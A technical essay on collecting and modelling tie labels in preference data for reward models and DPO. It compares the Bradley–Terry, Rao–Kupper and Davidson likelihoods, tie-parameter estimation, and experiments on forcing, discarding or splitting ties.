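A tie button can distinguish unanimous indifference from an even split of firm preferences, which forced choices cannot. With ten annotators, unanimous indifference gives ten ties, and an even split gives five wins for each answer. Averaging the labels erases this difference if a tie counts as half a win, because both cases then average 0.5. The reward model can learn the difference only if the dataset keeps the individual labels.

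Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets previously released only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer in 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5, and the difference between the ratings was taken as the preference. Leaving aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

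Mistakes explain only some of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues examined samples by hand and found that the preferred amount of detail played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift, and one answer has 356 words while the other has 53. Two annotators who disagree about these answers may both be reporting their preferences correctly.

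An ordinary reward model doesn't recover the distinction. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on majority labels from MultiPref. The higher-scoring answer had an average predicted win probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed on a winner, and still 0.66 when most of them had declared a tie. Training on every annotator's label lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.58. On pairs with diverging preferences, the predicted margins were similar to those on pairs where annotators agreed.

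They then tested whether a small margin could identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen pair of this kind has a smaller margin than a pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, scoring between 0.44 and 0.49 across the two datasets.

A model that also predicted how much opinions vary, and was trained on ties and the strength of each preference, scored 0.615 on MultiPref. It was as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model at predicting which answer people preferred. A similar model whose training ignored ties and preference strength scored 0.549. The two models also differed in how they treated related answers, so ties alone may not account for the gap. Still, the result shows that individual labels contain information that majority votes discard.

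The number of annotators a pair needs depends on how evenly people are divided. If the population is split evenly and everyone has a firm preference, four annotators have an 88% chance of including at least one from each side. If the division is 80–20, the chance falls to 59%. One annotator can't reveal a split, and a single "equally good" label shows only that one person was indifferent.

Filtering for agreement can remove nearly all the ties. For a test set in *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotions, three annotators compared two descriptions of each of 1,000 videos and could declare a tie. The organisers kept the 380 comparisons with a consensus. Only one of these was a tie, and they removed it as ambiguous, leaving 379. Ties still needn't have been rare in the individual judgements. If each annotator independently declared a tie 10% of the time, all three would do so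 in only one comparison out of 1,000.

### Which labels to collect

An annotation form for reward model training data could first ask "Which answer is better?" and offer four choices: A, B, "equally good" and "cannot say". The instructions should define "equally good" as not minding which answer the user receives, so it also covers two equally poor answers. Annotators who choose "cannot say" then pick a reason, either "I would need to check something" or "each is better in a way I cannot weigh against the other". A separate question asks whether each answer is acceptable.

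| Addition to a forced choice | What a model can learn from it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Equally good" | When people are indifferent | Fewer labels with a winner: about 19 in 100 name none if annotators declare ties as often as arena voters |
| "I would need to check something" | Which labels to leave out until someone has checked | An extra click when it applies, and a second, better-informed annotator |
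| "Cannot weigh them" | Where annotators have no ranking to predict | An extra click when it applies, and no preference label for the pair |
| "Is this answer acceptable?" | Whether the better answer is good enough | Two extra clicks on every pair, and fixed reference answers to correct for drift |
| Four annotators per pair | Where people disagree | Four times the labels for each pair |

The last addition is the most expensive, but it needn't cover the whole dataset. If four people judge a tenth of the pairs and one person judges each of the others, the total number of labels rises by 30%. The developer should choose the pairs that four people judge at random, because selecting pairs that already look close would give a misleading estimate of how often people disagree.

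More buttons also give annotators more ways to avoid a difficult judgment. Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to use "can't tell" only if they were truly confused. A developer can check for overuse by showing some pairs again with the answers in the opposite order. An annotator who first calls a pair equal and then firmly prefers one answer may not have read both carefully. The same check works for forced choices. Annotators who guess at random will contradict themselves about half the time, and those who always click the left answer will contradict themselves every time.

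It is harder to check whether "equally good" means indifference. One test is to take two tied answers, A and B, improve A noticeably, and ask the annotator to compare the new version with B. If the annotator's judgments form a preorder and A and B were equal, the improved A must win. If it still ties with B, the annotator may have been unable to compare the answers, or the remaining difference may be too small to notice. The test requires someone to write a new answer, so it is practical only for a small sample.

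If the budget allows only one extra button, it should be "equally good", because it spares indifferent annotators from picking a winner arbitrarily and adds no step. The next priority is to have several people judge a random tenth of the pairs, because one annotator doesn't know what the others prefer. The acceptability question matters most when both answers are often poor. Without it, a policy can learn to prefer the better of two wrong answers, and the labels won't show that both were wrong.

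## Preference models with a tie outcome

The Bradley–Terry model gives "equally good" a probability of zero, so developers who collect that label need a different likelihood to train on it. Statisticians faced the same problem in taste tests and consumer surveys, where people often have no preference. Two of their solutions are still standard, and each adds one parameter to the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper (1967) derived theirs from the limits of a judge's perception, and Davidson (1970) from a rule about odds.

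### Rao–Kupper: a judge who misses small differences

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes Rao and Kupper's model as one in which the judge estimates the difference between two items with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is too close to zero. Let d be the true reward margin of B over A and d + e the judge's estimate. The error e follows a logistic distribution that is symmetric around zero, and e is below any value x with probability σ(x).

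A judge without a threshold picks B whenever the estimate d + e is above 0, which happens with probability σ(d), as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the judge has a threshold, they name a winner only when the estimate is more than log θ away from zero, where θ is at least 1.

- B wins if d + e is above log θ, so P(B beats A) = σ(d − log θ).
- A wins if d + e is below −log θ, so P(A beats B) = σ(−d − log θ).
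- Otherwise the judge declares a tie. Subtracting the two win probabilities from 1 gives P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · P(B beats A) · P(A beats B).

In terms of the scores, the first formula is exp r(B) / (exp r(B) + θ exp r(A)). This is the Bradley–Terry probability that B beats an opponent θ times as strong as A. When θ = 1, it reduces to the standard Bradley–Terry formula, and ties have zero probability.

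If θ is 3, the threshold log θ is 1.10. Two answers with equal scores then each win with probability 0.25 and tie with probability 0.5. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proposed this model as a likelihood for reward models.

### Davidson: a tie button that leaves the odds alone

Davidson's model keeps Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of B beating A are exp(d). If the axiom holds, adding a tie button reduces both answers' votes by the same proportion, so the odds among the remaining votes are still exp(d).

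This fixes the ratio of the two win probabilities but not the number of ties. Davidson therefore added the requirement that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. Scores are logarithms of strengths, so a tie behaves like an option whose score lies halfway between the two answers' scores, plus a constant. We can write

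P(tie) = 2ν · √(P(B beats A) · P(A beats B)),

where ν is zero or more. If P(A beats B) is p, then P(B beats A) is p · exp(d) and P(tie) is 2ν · p · exp(d/2). The three have to add up to 1, which determines p. After multiplying through by exp(−d/2), the result is

- P(B beats A) = exp(d/2) / Z
- P(A beats B) = exp(−d/2) / Z
- P(tie) = 2ν / Z

with Z = exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν. In code, this is a softmax over the three numbers d/2, −d/2 and log 2ν. With ν = 0, it reduces to Bradley–Terry.

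When ν is 1, the model describes an annotator who makes two independent Bradley–Terry judgments, each at half the margin, and declares a tie whenever the two disagree. B wins with probability σ(d/2)², A wins with probability σ(−d/2)², and they tie otherwise.

Published formulas use different symbols for these parameters, which makes them easy to miscopy. Davidson wrote the tie term without the 2. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) does the same and calls the parameter δ. This δ equals 2ν, so a value of 1 makes equal answers tie a third of the time instead of half. Several papers use ν for Rao and Kupper's θ. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints the Rao–Kupper win probability with θ multiplying the winner's strength instead of the loser's. Under that formula, with the paper's θ of 5, no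 answer could win more than 20% of the time. The three printed probabilities still add up to 1 when the scores are equal, so checking an implementation also requires adding them up when the scores are far apart.

### What a margin means in each model

According to Firth and colleagues, Davidson's win probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry once ties are set aside. A margin of 1.2 means B wins 3.3 times as often as A, for any ν. The Rao–Kupper model doesn't have this property. With θ = 3 and the same margin, B wins 5.8 times as often as A, because the threshold removes a larger share of A's wins than of B's.

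The same labels therefore produce different scores under the two models. Suppose many annotators label a pair, and their labels follow the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3 and a margin of 1.2. They choose the better answer 53% of the time, the worse one 9% of the time, and a tie 38% of the time. A Davidson model with ν = 1 fits these labels best with a margin of 1.86. It predicts similar percentages (51%, 8% and 41%), but its margin is about 1.5 times as large. A developer who switches from Rao–Kupper to Davidson without raising β will therefore move the policy further from its starting point, because the policy's odds change by a factor of exp(d/β).

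Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, concluded that the two models give very similar results and that choosing between them is a matter of intuitive appeal. Pairs in which one answer is clearly better can still help to decide. In the Rao–Kupper model, ties can outnumber wins for the worse answer by at most θ² − 1 to 1, which is 8 to 1 for θ = 3. In Davidson's model, the ratio at a margin of d is 2ν · exp(d/2), which has no upper limit. With ν = 1, it is about 15 to 1 at a margin of 4 and 40 to 1 at a margin of 6. If annotators often call lopsided pairs equal but almost never prefer the worse answer, Davidson's model will fit better.

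### The loss and what each label does to the scores

To train on wins and ties, a developer minimizes the sum of the negative log probabilities of the labels. For a win, d is the winner's score minus the loser's, while for a tie, either score can be subtracted from the other.

| Label | Rao–Kupper loss | Davidson loss |
|---|---|---|
| Win | −log σ(d − log θ) | log Z − d/2 |
| Tie | −log σ(d − log θ) − log σ(−d − log θ) − log(θ² − 1) | log Z − log 2ν |

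DPO can use the same losses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that the formula for DPO's implicit reward doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can insert the implicit margin into either column of the table.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin shows how strongly each label moves the scores. A win label always raises the margin. In the Rao–Kupper model, the size of the derivative for a win is 1 minus the predicted probability of that win, so a win that the model already gave a high probability has little effect. A tie label moves the margin towards zero. The size of the derivative for a tie is the difference between the two answers' win probabilities in the Rao–Kupper model and half that difference in Davidson's, so it is zero when the scores are equal.

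| Margin | Push from a win: Bradley–Terry | Push from a win: Rao–Kupper (θ = 3) | Push from a win: Davidson (ν = 1) | Pull from a tie: Rao–Kupper | Pull from a tie: Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

Rao–Kupper pulls the scores of tied answers together about three times as hard as Davidson at these margins. Most of the difference comes from the formulas for the tie probability. Rao–Kupper's tie probability is a constant times the product of the two win probabilities. The loss for a tie is therefore the sum of the losses for a win by A and a win by B, minus a constant, so a tie has the same effect on the scores as one win for each answer. Davidson's formula uses the square root of the product, so a tie has the effect of half a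 win for each. Bradley's equations for estimating the strengths contain the same weights. The rest of the difference arises because Rao–Kupper's win probabilities change faster as the margin grows.

Because of this equivalence, ten annotators who all declare a tie affect the scores in a Davidson model exactly as ten annotators who split five to five would. In a Rao–Kupper model, the ten ties have twice the weight but still move the scores towards a margin of zero. If θ or ν is fixed in advance, the scores therefore can't distinguish unanimous indifference from an even split of firm preferences. A model can represent that difference only in the tie parameter.

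### Non-transitive indifference as probabilities

The earlier semiorder example had scores of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for C, and a sharp threshold. The Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3 replaces the threshold with these probabilities:

| Pair | Margin | Higher-scoring answer wins | Tie | Lower-scoring answer wins | Likeliest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.15 | tie |
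| B and C | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.15 | tie |
| A and C | 1.2 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.09 | C wins |

The likeliest labels are the same as with the sharp threshold: two ties and a win for C over A.

In the Rao–Kupper model, the probability of a tie divided by the probability that B wins is (θ² − 1) · P(A beats B). This ratio falls to 1 at a margin of d = log(θ − 2/θ), which is 0.85 for θ = 3. Beyond that margin, a tie is no longer the most likely label. This cut-off is below the judge's threshold of 1.10, the margin at which B's chance of winning reaches one half. Between 0.85 and 1.10, a win for B is the most likely of the three labels but has a probability below 50%.

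In Davidson's model, the cut-off is 2 log 2ν, or 1.39 for ν = 1, so it predicts a tie for all three pairs when the scores are 0, 0.6 and 1.2. Reproducing the pattern requires more widely spaced scores, such as 0, 0.9 and 1.8.

In both models, the most likely label is a win exactly when the margin exceeds a fixed cut-off, so the most likely labels for any set of answers form a semiorder. If θ is 2 or less, or ν is one half or less, the cut-off disappears and a tie is never the most likely label for answers with different scores. The model can still predict the right number of ties, but a developer who looks only at the most likely label would wrongly conclude that it predicts none.

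Actual labels often differ from the most likely ones. If annotators judge the three pairs independently, the most probable of the 27 possible patterns, two ties and a win for C over A, has a probability of 11%. The labels form a cycle 2.6% of the time. If annotators had to flip a coin instead of declaring a tie, 21% of the label sets would be cycles, and most of those cycles would come from the coin flips.

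### Setting the tie parameter

Two equally good answers tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) in the Rao–Kupper model and ν/(1 + ν) in Davidson's. A developer who expects such answers to tie at a rate of t can therefore set θ to (1 + t)/(1 − t) or ν to t/(1 − t). Chen, Yang and colleagues assumed a rate of one half, which gives θ = 3 and ν = 1, and did not tune these values. Liu, Liu and colleagues chose θ = 5 empirically for a reward model that scores generated videos, and *Reward Lightning* uses the same value. This value implies that equally good videos tie two thirds of the time.

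The share of ties in a dataset gives a lower bound on θ and ν. Both models predict the most ties when the scores are equal, so the tie rate between answers with equal scores must be at least the overall rate. In the Chatbot Arena log where voters chose "tie" in 18.7% of battles, θ would have to be at least 1.46 and ν at least 0.23.

A poor choice of θ distorts the scores. Suppose the labels for a pair follow the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3 and a margin of 0.6, but the developer trains with θ = 5. The best-fitting margin is then 0.86. With θ = 5 the model predicts more ties than the labels contain, and training can only fit the extra wins by moving the scores further apart. The policy will then be trained as if the better answer were more strongly preferred than it is.

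The tie parameter ν can instead be estimated from the data. In a Davidson model, the derivative of the loss with respect to log ν is the predicted number of ties minus the observed number. As Firth and colleagues note, the best-fitting ν therefore makes the two numbers equal. If the data contain no ties, the estimate is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Estimation can also fail when there are ties. Hunter shows that both models have a unique best fit if there is at least one tie and, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has an item that beats one in the other. Our three labels don't meet the second condition, because A never wins. With scores of 0, m and 2m and a threshold of 1.5m, the probability of the labels under the Rao–Kupper model keeps rising as m grows, so m and θ have no best values.

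Fixing θ prevents this, but the predictions still depend on its value. Training on those three labels alone with θ = 3 gives scores of about 0, 0.9 and 1.8. A margin of 0.9 is just above the cut-off, so the predicted probability that B beats A is 45%, against 43% for a tie, although the label was a tie. With θ = 5, the fitted margins are 1.16, which is below the cut-off of 1.53, and 2.32, which is above it, so the most likely outcomes match the labels.

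A prior can also keep the scores from growing without limit. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applies the Rao–Kupper model with such a prior to tournaments between arguments written by a language model. Without the prior, an argument that wins all its comparisons would get an infinite score. The scores, after a length penalty, serve as rewards for training the policy.

Preference datasets for reward models rarely meet Hunter's condition, because most answers appear in only one or a few comparisons. A network can still learn from these datasets, since all the scores depend on the same weights. But a large network can memorise its training labels, and a tie parameter estimated from the same pairs would then reflect the memorised margins, so it is safer to estimate the parameter on held-out pairs.

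*Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) argues for a similar separation in chess and other contests. It recommends estimating the strengths first and then estimating the tendency to draw with the strengths held fixed, whereas Davidson estimated them together. For a reward model, this means training the scores with the tie parameter set to a reasonable value, such as θ = 3 or ν = 1, and then fitting that parameter to held-out labels. Because a wrong initial value stretches or shrinks the margins, the developer should fit a common scale factor for the scores along with the tie parameter. The second step fits only these two numbers, so a few thousand held-out pairs should be enough.

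### One parameter for everyone?

A model with a single tie parameter predicts that equally good answers tie equally often on every prompt. For example, 100 annotators might compare a pair of answers to each of two prompts. On a prompt asking for the capital of France, 90 declare a tie and the other 10 split evenly. On a prompt asking for a poem, 10 declare a tie and the other 90 split evenly. The best-fitting margin is 0 for both pairs. The best single ν for both prompts is 1, which predicts 50 ties on each. With a separate ν for each prompt, the best values are 9 and 0.11, and the predictions match the labels.

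In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both models to Chatbot Arena votes and found evidence that one tie parameter is too few. With only one, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. A separate parameter for every pair of chatbots would have risked overfitting, so they gave each chatbot its own tie parameters and combined those of the two chatbots in a battle. This reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude. Some of the improvement may not carry over to reward models. Two chatbots' answers are nearly equal on some prompts and far apart on others, and a reward model can already represent that variation through its margins.

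To let the parameter vary by prompt, a developer can give the reward model a second output that predicts log θ or log ν from the prompt alone. If the prediction also depended on the answers, the model could fit a tie by raising the parameter for that pair instead of moving the two scores closer together. This can still happen to some extent with a prompt-only output when each prompt has only one pair of answers, so training needs several pairs per prompt or a penalty that keeps the predictions near a common value.

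Bradley describes log θ as a threshold associated with a judge's ability to discriminate, which suggests giving each annotator a separate θ. In the Rao–Kupper model, a win label then counts for more if it comes from someone who seldom names a winner. When two answers have equal scores, the gradient of a win's log-likelihood with respect to the score margin is θ/(1 + θ), which is 0.6 for an annotator with a θ of 1.5 and 0.9 for one with a θ of 9. In Davidson's model, this gradient is 0.5 for every annotator. Annotator parameters are easy to estimate because each annotator usually labels hundreds of pairs, but a high value may reflect haste instead of poor discrimination. Repeating some pairs with the answers in the opposite order can help distinguish the two.

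None of these refinements helps if a tie label doesn't mean that the answers are close in quality. *SoliReward* (2025) describes a video reward model trained with annotators who judged each video separately, for example on whether it showed deformed bodies. Two videos that both fail can differ greatly in how bad they are. Treating such pairs as ties made the reward model less accurate than leaving them out. For the same reason, labels such as "both are bad" and "cannot say" should stay out of the tie term.

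## Choosing whether to force, discard, split or model ties

Once a developer has set aside labels such as "both are bad", the remaining ties mean that someone found two answers equally good. There are four ways to treat such a pair:

- Forcing names a winner anyway, because the form demands one or because a script picks one.
- Discarding leaves the pair out of training.
- Splitting counts the pair as half a win for each answer.
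- Modelling uses a likelihood with a tie outcome, such as Rao–Kupper or Davidson.

Forcing, discarding and splitting ties all keep the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so they require changes only to the data. They can still lead to quite different scores.

### Forcing a winner

If answers A, B and C are equally good and an annotator flips a coin for each of the three pairs, there are eight equally likely outcomes. Six are rankings and two are cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse). Cycles become more likely with more answers. Four answers have six pairs and 64 possible outcomes, of which 40 contain a cycle. With nine answers, only about five outcomes in a million are free of cycles.

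When forced labels on three tied answers form a cycle, they don't distort the scores. Each answer wins once and loses once, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, which is correct for tied answers. Labels that form any of the six possible rankings do distort the scores. No label contradicts the ranking, so the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, and nothing in the loss limits the gap between them.

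The same happens when a pair is labeled only once, by an annotator who picks an answer by chance. Once the loss on that pair falls to 0.01, the margin is 4.6, and the reward model predicts that 99% of annotators will choose the same answer.

Existing datasets contain many such labels. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, by Liu and colleagues, gives examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of forced choices between chatbot answers. In one, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The dataset records a winner, although ten reward models trained on it gave the pair an average margin of only 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between models.

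If annotators forced to choose between tied answers pick either one with equal probability, and the reward model sees thousands of similar ties, the errors mostly cancel and forcing becomes a noisy form of splitting. But an indifferent annotator may favor the longer answer or the one on the left, and more data will not cancel that bias.

### What happens to the margin

Suppose annotators can declare ties and the true margin of B over A is 1. If they follow the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3, B wins 47.5% of comparisons, A wins 10.9% and the rest are ties. With unlimited labels, a Bradley–Terry model estimates the margin as the logarithm of the ratio of B's wins to A's.

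- Discarding the ties leaves 47.5 wins for B to every 10.9 for A, and log(47.5/10.9) is 1.47.
- Splitting the ties adds 20.8 points to each side, and log(68.3/31.7) is 0.77.

If the annotators instead follow the Davidson model with ν = 1, B wins 38.7% of the time, A wins 14.3% and 47.0% are ties. By the same steps, discarding ties gives a margin of log(38.7/14.3) = 1.00, and splitting them gives log(62.2/37.8) = 0.50. Forcing a choice gives the same margins as splitting if annotators guess fairly.

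The table adds what each tie model recovers from the same labels, including labels that follow the other model.

| Treatment | Recovered margin if Rao–Kupper (θ = 3) is true | Recovered margin if Davidson (ν = 1) is true |
|---|---|---|
| Discard ties, fit Bradley–Terry | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Split ties, fit Bradley–Terry | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Fit Rao–Kupper with θ = 3 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Fit Davidson with ν = 1 | 1.54 | 1.00 |

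The answer with more wins gets the higher score whether ties are discarded, split or modeled. Discarding leaves both answers' wins unchanged, and splitting adds the same amount to each. Forcing annotators to choose can reverse the order if their guesses lean one way. In the Davidson example, A overtakes B once more than 76% of the indifferent annotators choose A, perhaps because it is longer.

A tie model recovers the true margin only if it matches how annotators decide on ties. Fitting a Davidson model to labels generated by a Rao–Kupper model overstates the margin slightly more than discarding the ties does. Anyone who chooses a tie model to estimate margins accurately therefore needs evidence about which model fits the annotators.

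How much the margins grow or shrink depends on how common ties are. Let t be the share of comparisons between two equally good answers that end in a tie. For small margins, discarding ties multiplies the true margin by 1 + t under Rao–Kupper and leaves it unchanged under Davidson. Splitting them multiplies it by 1 − t² under Rao–Kupper and by 1 − t under Davidson. If t were the same for every prompt, the developer could largely compensate by changing β. But in the earlier example, t was 90% for a factual question and 10% for a request for a poem, so splitting under Davidson would turn a true margin of 1 into 0.10 on the first prompt and 0.90 on the second.

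The shrinkage caused by splitting ties may not be an error. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and 90 call them equal, nine prefer B and one prefers A. Discarding the ties gives a margin of 2.20, as does a Davidson model with ν fitted to this pair alone. Splitting them gives 0.16, because it counts all 100 people rather than only the ten who had a preference. If the scores are to train a policy that has to stay near its starting point, the smaller margin seems the better guide, because less of the policy's limited change goes toward a difference that few people notice.

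### Splitting is a Davidson model

The Davidson rows and the splitting rows in the table differ by a factor of exactly two. This is no coincidence. When ν = 1, the denominator Z of the Davidson probabilities is a perfect square:

exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2 = (exp(d/4) + exp(−d/4))².

Taking logarithms gives these losses:

- for a win, −2 log σ(d/2)
- for a tie, −log σ(d/2) − log σ(−d/2) − log 2

Apart from the constant log 2, these are twice the Bradley–Terry losses for a win and a split tie at a margin of d/2. A developer who splits ties is therefore fitting a Davidson model with ν = 1 and every score halved. In DPO, where the scores are proportional to β, splitting ties at β = 0.1 is the same as using the Davidson loss at β = 0.2.

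Rao–Kupper has a similar shortcut, since its ties count as one win for each answer. A developer can enter each tie twice, once with each answer as the winner, and subtract log θ from every winner's margin before applying the logistic loss.

The choice between splitting and modelling ties therefore matters mainly when the developer wants to fit the tie parameter to the data, let it vary between prompts, or use the Rao–Kupper model to pull the scores of tied answers together more strongly. A tie model also gives the probability of a tie, but a developer who has split the ties can calculate one by doubling the scores and putting them into the Davidson formula.

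### A bias theorem and a doubtful correction

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of the 0.77 in the table. They assume that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model and, when the form offers no tie option, pick at random between answers they find equal. A Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited labels of this kind then recovers

d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))]

in place of the true margin d. The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so forced choices make differences look smaller than they are. Its size never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 for θ = 3 and 0.96 for θ = 5.

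This limit makes the bias relatively harmless for large margins, but the limit depends on assuming the Rao–Kupper model. Under the Davidson model with ν = 1, the bias is always half the margin, so it has no limit.

The theorem is about margins averaged over unlimited labels, so it doesn't contradict the earlier point that one coin flip can drive a margin up without limit. Forced guesses pull margins towards zero when many annotators label each pair, but they push individual margins away from zero when each pair has one annotator and the network is large enough to memorise the labels.

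To see how much the bias matters in practice, Liu and colleagues invented a reward function, generated labels from it with the Rao–Kupper model and trained two copies of the same network. They trained one on the labels with ties included, using the Rao–Kupper loss, and the other with each tie replaced by a random winner, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The first copy's average error in recovering the true margins was smaller by only 0.021 for θ = 2, 0.024 for θ = 5 and 0.035 for θ = 10.

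They also propose a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, the algorithm treats the network's current margin as biased, solves the formula above for the true margin that would produce it, and uses that larger margin in the Bradley–Terry loss.

As printed, the correction goes in the wrong direction. Suppose θ = 3 and the true margin is 1. The labels then fit a Bradley–Terry margin of 0.77, so training settles when the margin in the loss is 0.77. The algorithm enlarges the network's margin before using it in the loss, so the network's own margin settles at 0.58, which is the true margin shrunk twice. Applying the formula to the network's margin in the forward direction would work, because the margin in the loss would then be 0.77 exactly when the network's margin is 1.

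The algorithm nevertheless raised accuracy when Liu and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-160M, a very small language model, on HH-RLHF. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model's implicit rewards agreed with the human choice, was 0.533 without the correction, 0.558 with θ = 2, 0.604 with θ = 5 and 0.596 with θ = 10. The enlarged margin makes training updates larger on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order and smaller on the others, which could help a weak model regardless of how its margins change.

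Chance may also have contributed. All four accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test sample of about 240 pairs and a standard error of about three percentage points for each accuracy. With the larger Pythia-2.8B, the corrected version's answers beat plain DPO's in 55.8% of decided comparisons judged by the language model Llama 3 and in 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2.

### Ties supplied by language models

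HH-RLHF has no tie labels, so Liu and colleagues used Llama 3 and Qwen2 to label pairs whose two answers were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 (about 0.5%) as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553 (about 2%). The fourfold difference evidently means the two models applied different standards, and no human checked either set of labels. Voters on Chatbot Arena chose "tie" in 18.7% of battles, though they were comparing different answers.

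The full dataset contained too few ties for training on it to show much of their effect. Liu and colleagues therefore built smaller training sets with different shares of ties, and trained Pythia-2.8B on each with plain DPO and with a Rao–Kupper version. For each tied pair, plain DPO used the winner recorded in the dataset. The Rao–Kupper version's win rate against plain DPO rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when the training set contained only ties.

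They take this as evidence that ties improve the reward model, but the result for ties alone has a simpler explanation. DPO starts with a policy identical to the reference policy, so every margin is 0, where the tie loss has zero gradient. A policy trained only on ties with the Rao–Kupper loss should therefore stay where it started. Plain DPO, trained on the same pairs with a winner named in each, lost to a policy that had learned essentially nothing. That is good evidence against forcing a winner, but it doesn't show that a policy learns anything from ties alone.

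### Ties chosen by automatic metrics

The experiments in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* are larger, but their ties are also machine-generated. Chen and colleagues had a language model translate each source sentence many times and scored the translations with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. For each sentence, they treated the best and worst translations as a clear preference and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie, so half of the training pairs were ties.

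One study used DPO to train a model on a full dataset of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, it then treated the pair with the smallest margin under that model as tied. This turned about 14,000 pairs, or 15%, into ties.

Plain DPO did worse when its training data included tied pairs with a winner forced on each. On Chinese–English translation, the starting model had a BLEURT score of 61.6. Plain DPO reached 67.1 with clear pairs only and at best 66.6 with forced ties added. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO also reached 67.1 with the ties included, while staying much closer to the reference policy. Their divergence from it at that score was as low as 12 and 13, respectively, compared with at least 29 for plain DPO on clear pairs.

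A test on the summaries suggests that the forced winners were close to arbitrary. Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained a model with plain DPO again. The new model's summaries beat human-written ones in 60.9% of comparisons, against 58.6% with the original labels. The researchers judged these comparisons with PairRM, a reward model they found to agree well with GPT-4.

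The experiments didn't include splitting as a separate treatment. But the Davidson version used ν = 1, so it was equivalent to splitting at half its β. The factor of two in the loss should matter little, because the optimizer rescales the gradients. The published summarization results therefore allow a comparison of three treatments at the same β, as the share of summaries that beat the human-written one:

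| β | Discard ties | Force ties | Split ties (Davidson at twice the β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 67.9% | 63.7% | 64.8% |
| 0.05 | 70.3% | 63.3% | 71.5% |
| 0.10 | 62.5% | 57.4% | 66.0% |

Each figure comes from 256 summaries and has a standard error of about three points. Forcing comes last in every row. The results don't show whether discarding or splitting is better. Splitting is ahead in two rows and behind in one. On Chinese–English translation at β between 0.2 and 0.5, splitting scored 66.9 to 67.1, forcing 66.4 to 66.6 and discarding 66.2 to 66.5. Discarding caught up at larger values of β.

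The clearest benefit of using the ties was in the reward margins. Chen and colleagues tested the translation models on 3,980 new clear pairs and the same number of new tied pairs. They labelled each pair a win or a tie, whichever was more probable under the tie model. The table gives the results at β = 0.1, with the Rao–Kupper rule for the first three models and the Davidson rule for the last.

| Training | Accuracy on all pairs | Margins on clear pairs (mean ± standard deviation) | Margins on tied pairs |
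|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, ties discarded | 60.1% | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Plain DPO, ties forced | 67.0% | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper | 73.1% | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson | 73.8% | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

A model trained without ties routinely gave tied translations margins of 13 in either direction, and it identified only 33% of the tied pairs as ties. Forcing a preference on ties reduced that spread, but it reduced the margins on clear pairs by about as much. In both plain DPO models, the average margin on clear pairs was only 0.5 to 0.6 times the spread on tied pairs. In the two tie-aware models, it was more than twice the spread, so the ties did more there than make all the scores smaller.

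These results measure how well a model learns ties as defined by BLEURT, because BLEURT scores determined the training ties, the correct answers in the test and the quality ratings. Those scores can also be misleading. Plain DPO on clear pairs got its highest BLEURT score, 67.7, at β = 0.1, but its translations were about three times as long as the references, and another quality metric rated them below the starting model's.

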